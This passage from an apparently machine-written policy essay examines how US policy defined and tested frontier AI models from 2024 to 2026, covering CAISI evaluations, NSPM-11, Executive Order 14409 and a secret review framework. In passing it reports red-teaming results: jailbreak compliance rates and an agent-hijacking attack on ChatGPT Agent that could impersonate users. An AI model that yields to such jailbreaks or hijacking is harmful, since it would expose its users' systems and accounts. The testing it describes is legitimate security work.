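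The duties listed below those remarks were much closer to the old ones. CAISI would remain industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Autonomy and civil rights, both named in the memorandum, were not on the list. New duties included assessing foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

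Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie was more accurate about the testing that the memorandum ordered, because the agreements and the evaluations both continued, though Carvao's reading fits what CAISI chose to publish.

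CAISI's most prominent public reports were about Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such evaluations, and the models' weights were public, so CAISI could test them without permission. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the findings showed that "American AI dominates". The 2024 reports had included a warning that their comparisons could not reliably rank models.

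NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that Moonshot's model was China's most capable at its release but behind the leading American models. CAISI did both evaluations after the developers released the models, so neither counts as pre-deployment testing.

### The missing yardstick

The benchmark task mattered most for the definition, which assumed that someone could measure how close a model was to the cutting edge. The benchmarks that the memorandum required AISI to develop or recommend would have given officials a government-approved way to measure this. Nothing in NIST's list of releases looks like such a recommendation. The pilot on Llama used public benchmarks, but the testers thought two of the three were probably saturated.

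CAISI built something very like the missing yardstick a year late and for another purpose. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, it combined nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ, each question *j* gets a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

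p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. CAISI fitted the ability and difficulty values to the results, gave the five fields equal weight and rescaled ability so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of answering any given question correctly were about twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

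CAISI also measured ability in terms of time and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had made it look level with models about two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not fully public. An official could have applied the memorandum's definition by choosing a cut-off on a scale like this. Trump rescinded the memorandum five weeks later.

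### Was voluntary testing enough?

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the August 2024 agreements were "non-legally binding". A developer could refuse to take part, hand over a model too late for thorough testing, or release it whatever the testers found. Anthropic learned before launch that known jailbreaks usually worked on the upgraded Claude, but it was free to release the model without fixing that weakness. Coverage also depended on which developers signed. NIST did not announce agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until 5 May 2026, a month before the memorandum ended, and Meta was not among the five companies it had named by then.

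The case for the voluntary approach is that it gave the government access to models that no American law required developers to provide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) described the first agreements as coming amid a growing push for regulation, including California's SB 1047. The agreements outlasted both that bill and the federal reporting rule. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the newest agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

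The best-documented benefit of CAISI's testing involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product in July 2025 and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time. An intruder could have used the attack to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also reports that the work led to concrete security improvements. Both accounts come from participants with an interest in the work's success.

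This is good evidence that willing companies fix flaws they would want to fix anyway, but it doesn't show much about how a developer would act if the findings meant missing a launch date. CAISI kept most of its results confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 40 evaluations delayed or changed a release. A refusal would be just as hard to detect, because a company that declined to take part did not have to tell the public.

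## What replaced the definition under the Trump administration?

The directive that replaced the memorandum does not define a frontier model. The term that matters now, "covered frontier model", comes from an executive order that Trump signed three days before the directive. Under that order, the Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

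### Sixteen months without the parent order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. As the Congressional Research Service notes, he did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed senior advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

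The memorandum was an obvious candidate for that review because the revoked order had called for the memorandum. It nevertheless stayed in place until the White House expressly rescinded it in June 2026, which would have been unnecessary if officials had thought it had already lapsed.

After the revocation, the memorandum's definition of "dual-use foundation model" relied on an order that was no longer in force. When one American statute adopts a specific provision of another, courts usually treat the adopted text as surviving the other's repeal, and the same reasoning would have preserved this definition. Nobody had much reason to litigate the question, because the memorandum created no enforceable rights. The definition of "frontier AI model" was less exposed to the revocation, because the memorandum included its own wording for that term.

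The definition was probably losing practical importance by then. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The plan thus gave CAISI much the same work that Biden had given AISI, without formally defining "frontier".

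### The directive that ended it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does away with the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in one sentence, section 3(f). The phrase "frontier models" appears once, in section 2(a), where Trump orders agencies to make the most advanced of them broadly available to national security staff without delay. Section 6 defines eleven terms, including "AI security", "chain of command" and "steerability", but not "frontier model". Other sections refer to "the most advanced AI models" and "most cutting-edge AI technologies", without indicating whether these are the same thing.

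The omission is understandable because the directive is mainly about acquiring and using AI. An agency that wants the best available model doesn't need a cut-off for "near the cutting edge". AISI needed at least a rough cut-off because it had to decide which developers to approach about testing.

NSPM-11 gives no civilian body that task. Its fifteen addressees include the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Energy but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI. The text mentions neither CAISI nor NIST. The nearest equivalent is section 4(c), which directs the Pentagon, the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and attack. The partnerships may include joint exercises in which testers try to break a model.

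Most of the testing that NSPM-11 requires is meant to check that the systems agencies adopt are reliable, secure and controllable. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for this testing. A model could pass all of these checks and still be capable of helping someone outside the government build a weapon.

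The rescission removed Biden's instruction to seek tests of frontier models before release, but it did not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers, the first of which predated the memorandum.

### Reasons and reactions

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 calls the 2024 memorandum "an outdated document" that had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. NSPM-11 criticises "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations. Neither text identifies the provisions at fault, and neither criticises the definition or the testing of unreleased models.

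In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials now at the Council on Foreign Relations reach different conclusions about how much changed. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Biden approach routed frontier-model testing through NIST on a voluntary basis, while the new one "brings testing in-house" and makes assurance a term of the contract. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for national security agencies. He points to both presidents' emphasis on human accountability and to an already expected revision of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

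Horowitz and Nguyen are mostly discussing different things. Horowitz is right that military users of AI still answer to a chain of command, but that has little bearing on who examines a commercial model before its public release. Nguyen's account is more relevant to the definition, though it overstates how sharp the break was. The memorandum had already assigned classified testing to the NSA and the Department of Energy, and CAISI continued testing into June 2026 with its agreements intact. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) goes further than either, describing a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

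The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was more worried about the loss of the "associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that a framework issued with the 2024 memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect the Constitution and civil liberties but has no comparable list. EPIC's objection applies most strongly to the text as signed, because NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. Losing the framework probably affected more people than losing the definition.

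### The covered frontier model

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is mainly about cybersecurity. AI that can find flaws in software helps both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can exploit them. The order is meant to give defenders a head start. It also provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others. The grammar doesn't make it quite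 clear whether that phrase means setting the threshold or classifying a particular model, but the director seems to have final authority over both.

The same section describes a voluntary process for developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
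3. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to partners, not its release to the public. A developer that planned to reach its partners on 1 April could give the government access from 2 March. The order sets no interval between the partner and public releases. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, which is the closest the order comes to giving CAISI a role.

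Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

| | Frontier AI model (the memorandum, 2024) | Covered frontier model (Executive Order 14409, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is measured | reasoning, science and overall capabilities | advanced cyber capabilities |
| Kind of model | general-purpose only | any AI model |
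| Who decides | no named official | the Director of the NSA |
| Is the test public? | public benchmarks, or "similar assessments" | classified |
| Relative or absolute bar | relative to the best current models | a threshold, which officials can presumably revise |
| What follows for the developer | AISI may seek to test the model, if the developer agrees | the developer may offer access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

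Each category can include models that the other excludes. A narrow system built only to break into computers could be a covered frontier model, though it would never have been a frontier AI model. A model that led the world in science but was poor at hacking would meet only the 2024 definition. The order also has no separate test for help with biological or chemical weapons, which AISI had to look for in 2024. CAISI's voluntary agreements still allow testing for those risks.

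Naming one official settles who decides, which the memorandum had left open. Keeping the test secret also makes its questions less likely to leak into training data. But outsiders can't check the result, and a developer has to ask the government where it stands, when in 2024 it could at least have looked at a public leaderboard. The Congressional Research Service observed in July that the order itself did not define the term, and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

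### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, but Axios reported that the threshold was also classified.

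On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. What is publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The last two conditions had no clear definition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who gave the same account.

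If these accounts are right, the relative test of 2024 has returned in a vaguer form. "State-of-the-art" is as open to interpretation as "near the cutting-edge", and the reported wording, unlike the 2024 definition, doesn't refer to benchmarks. The description is also hard to reconcile with the order. An open model could meet the NSA's cyber threshold and still fall outside the framework because anyone can download it. A closed model might be state-of-the-art in general and dangerous in biology, yet not meet the cyber threshold. Perhaps a model has to satisfy both tests, but the public evidence doesn't confirm this.

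Excluding open models makes practical sense because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but that doesn't fully explain why the government wouldn't want to see such a model before its release. Nolan points out that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The exclusion could help open developers commercially by giving them fewer hurdles, or hurt them, since customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

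Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and planned to use reviewers from several agencies rather than one office. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and, according to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to suggest that a developer's own staff might lose some access to their model, which would be a notable restriction because companies often use new models internally long before they sell them. The phrase could also refer to government employees.

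Critics from several political camps objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, argued that this oversight belonged in an agency that people could see and question. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, urged him to publish the framework. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said that the framework was still evolving. CBS News reported on 10 September that it remained unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

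Chilson seems right to distinguish the test questions, which could spoil the test if published, from the procedure, which would not. A developer outside the briefings needs to know the procedure to volunteer.

### Is it voluntary in practice?

Law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture". It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, although CAISI had done earlier tests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

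The order's text supports the government's side of this argument. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule in the order, and section 3(c) helps prevent later officials from reading a licensing power into it. But that clause covers only section 3. The government can still use other powers over a model it dislikes, and it did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

On 12 June the White House imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that Anthropic took both models completely offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented and wrote that it had forced the models' removal.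 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

This episode is good evidence that the government can push a leading model off the market without a licensing law. It is weaker evidence that the review is compulsory, because the stated reason was suspected foreign access, not a refusal to cooperate. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer for review would have noticed the episode. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the government's action against Anthropic might affect industry compliance.

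Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to drop those terms. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which bars vendors from disabling systems the military depends on. Refusing a model review is not among the stated grounds for ending a contract, but a company that sells to the government has reasons outside section 3 to stay on good terms with it.

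Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework with the White House on 4 August. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. They may have agreed because they want help finding flaws or because they fear the alternative, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it attaches rewards or penalties to taking part.

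### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that the accord uses it to refer to AI broadly. The accord's central term therefore doesn't separate the most advanced models from the rest.

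Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord's commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. These are features of a company more than of a model, so the accord resembles the entity-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. However, it lacks the force of law, and it covers companies because they signed it, not because they passed a spending threshold. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.
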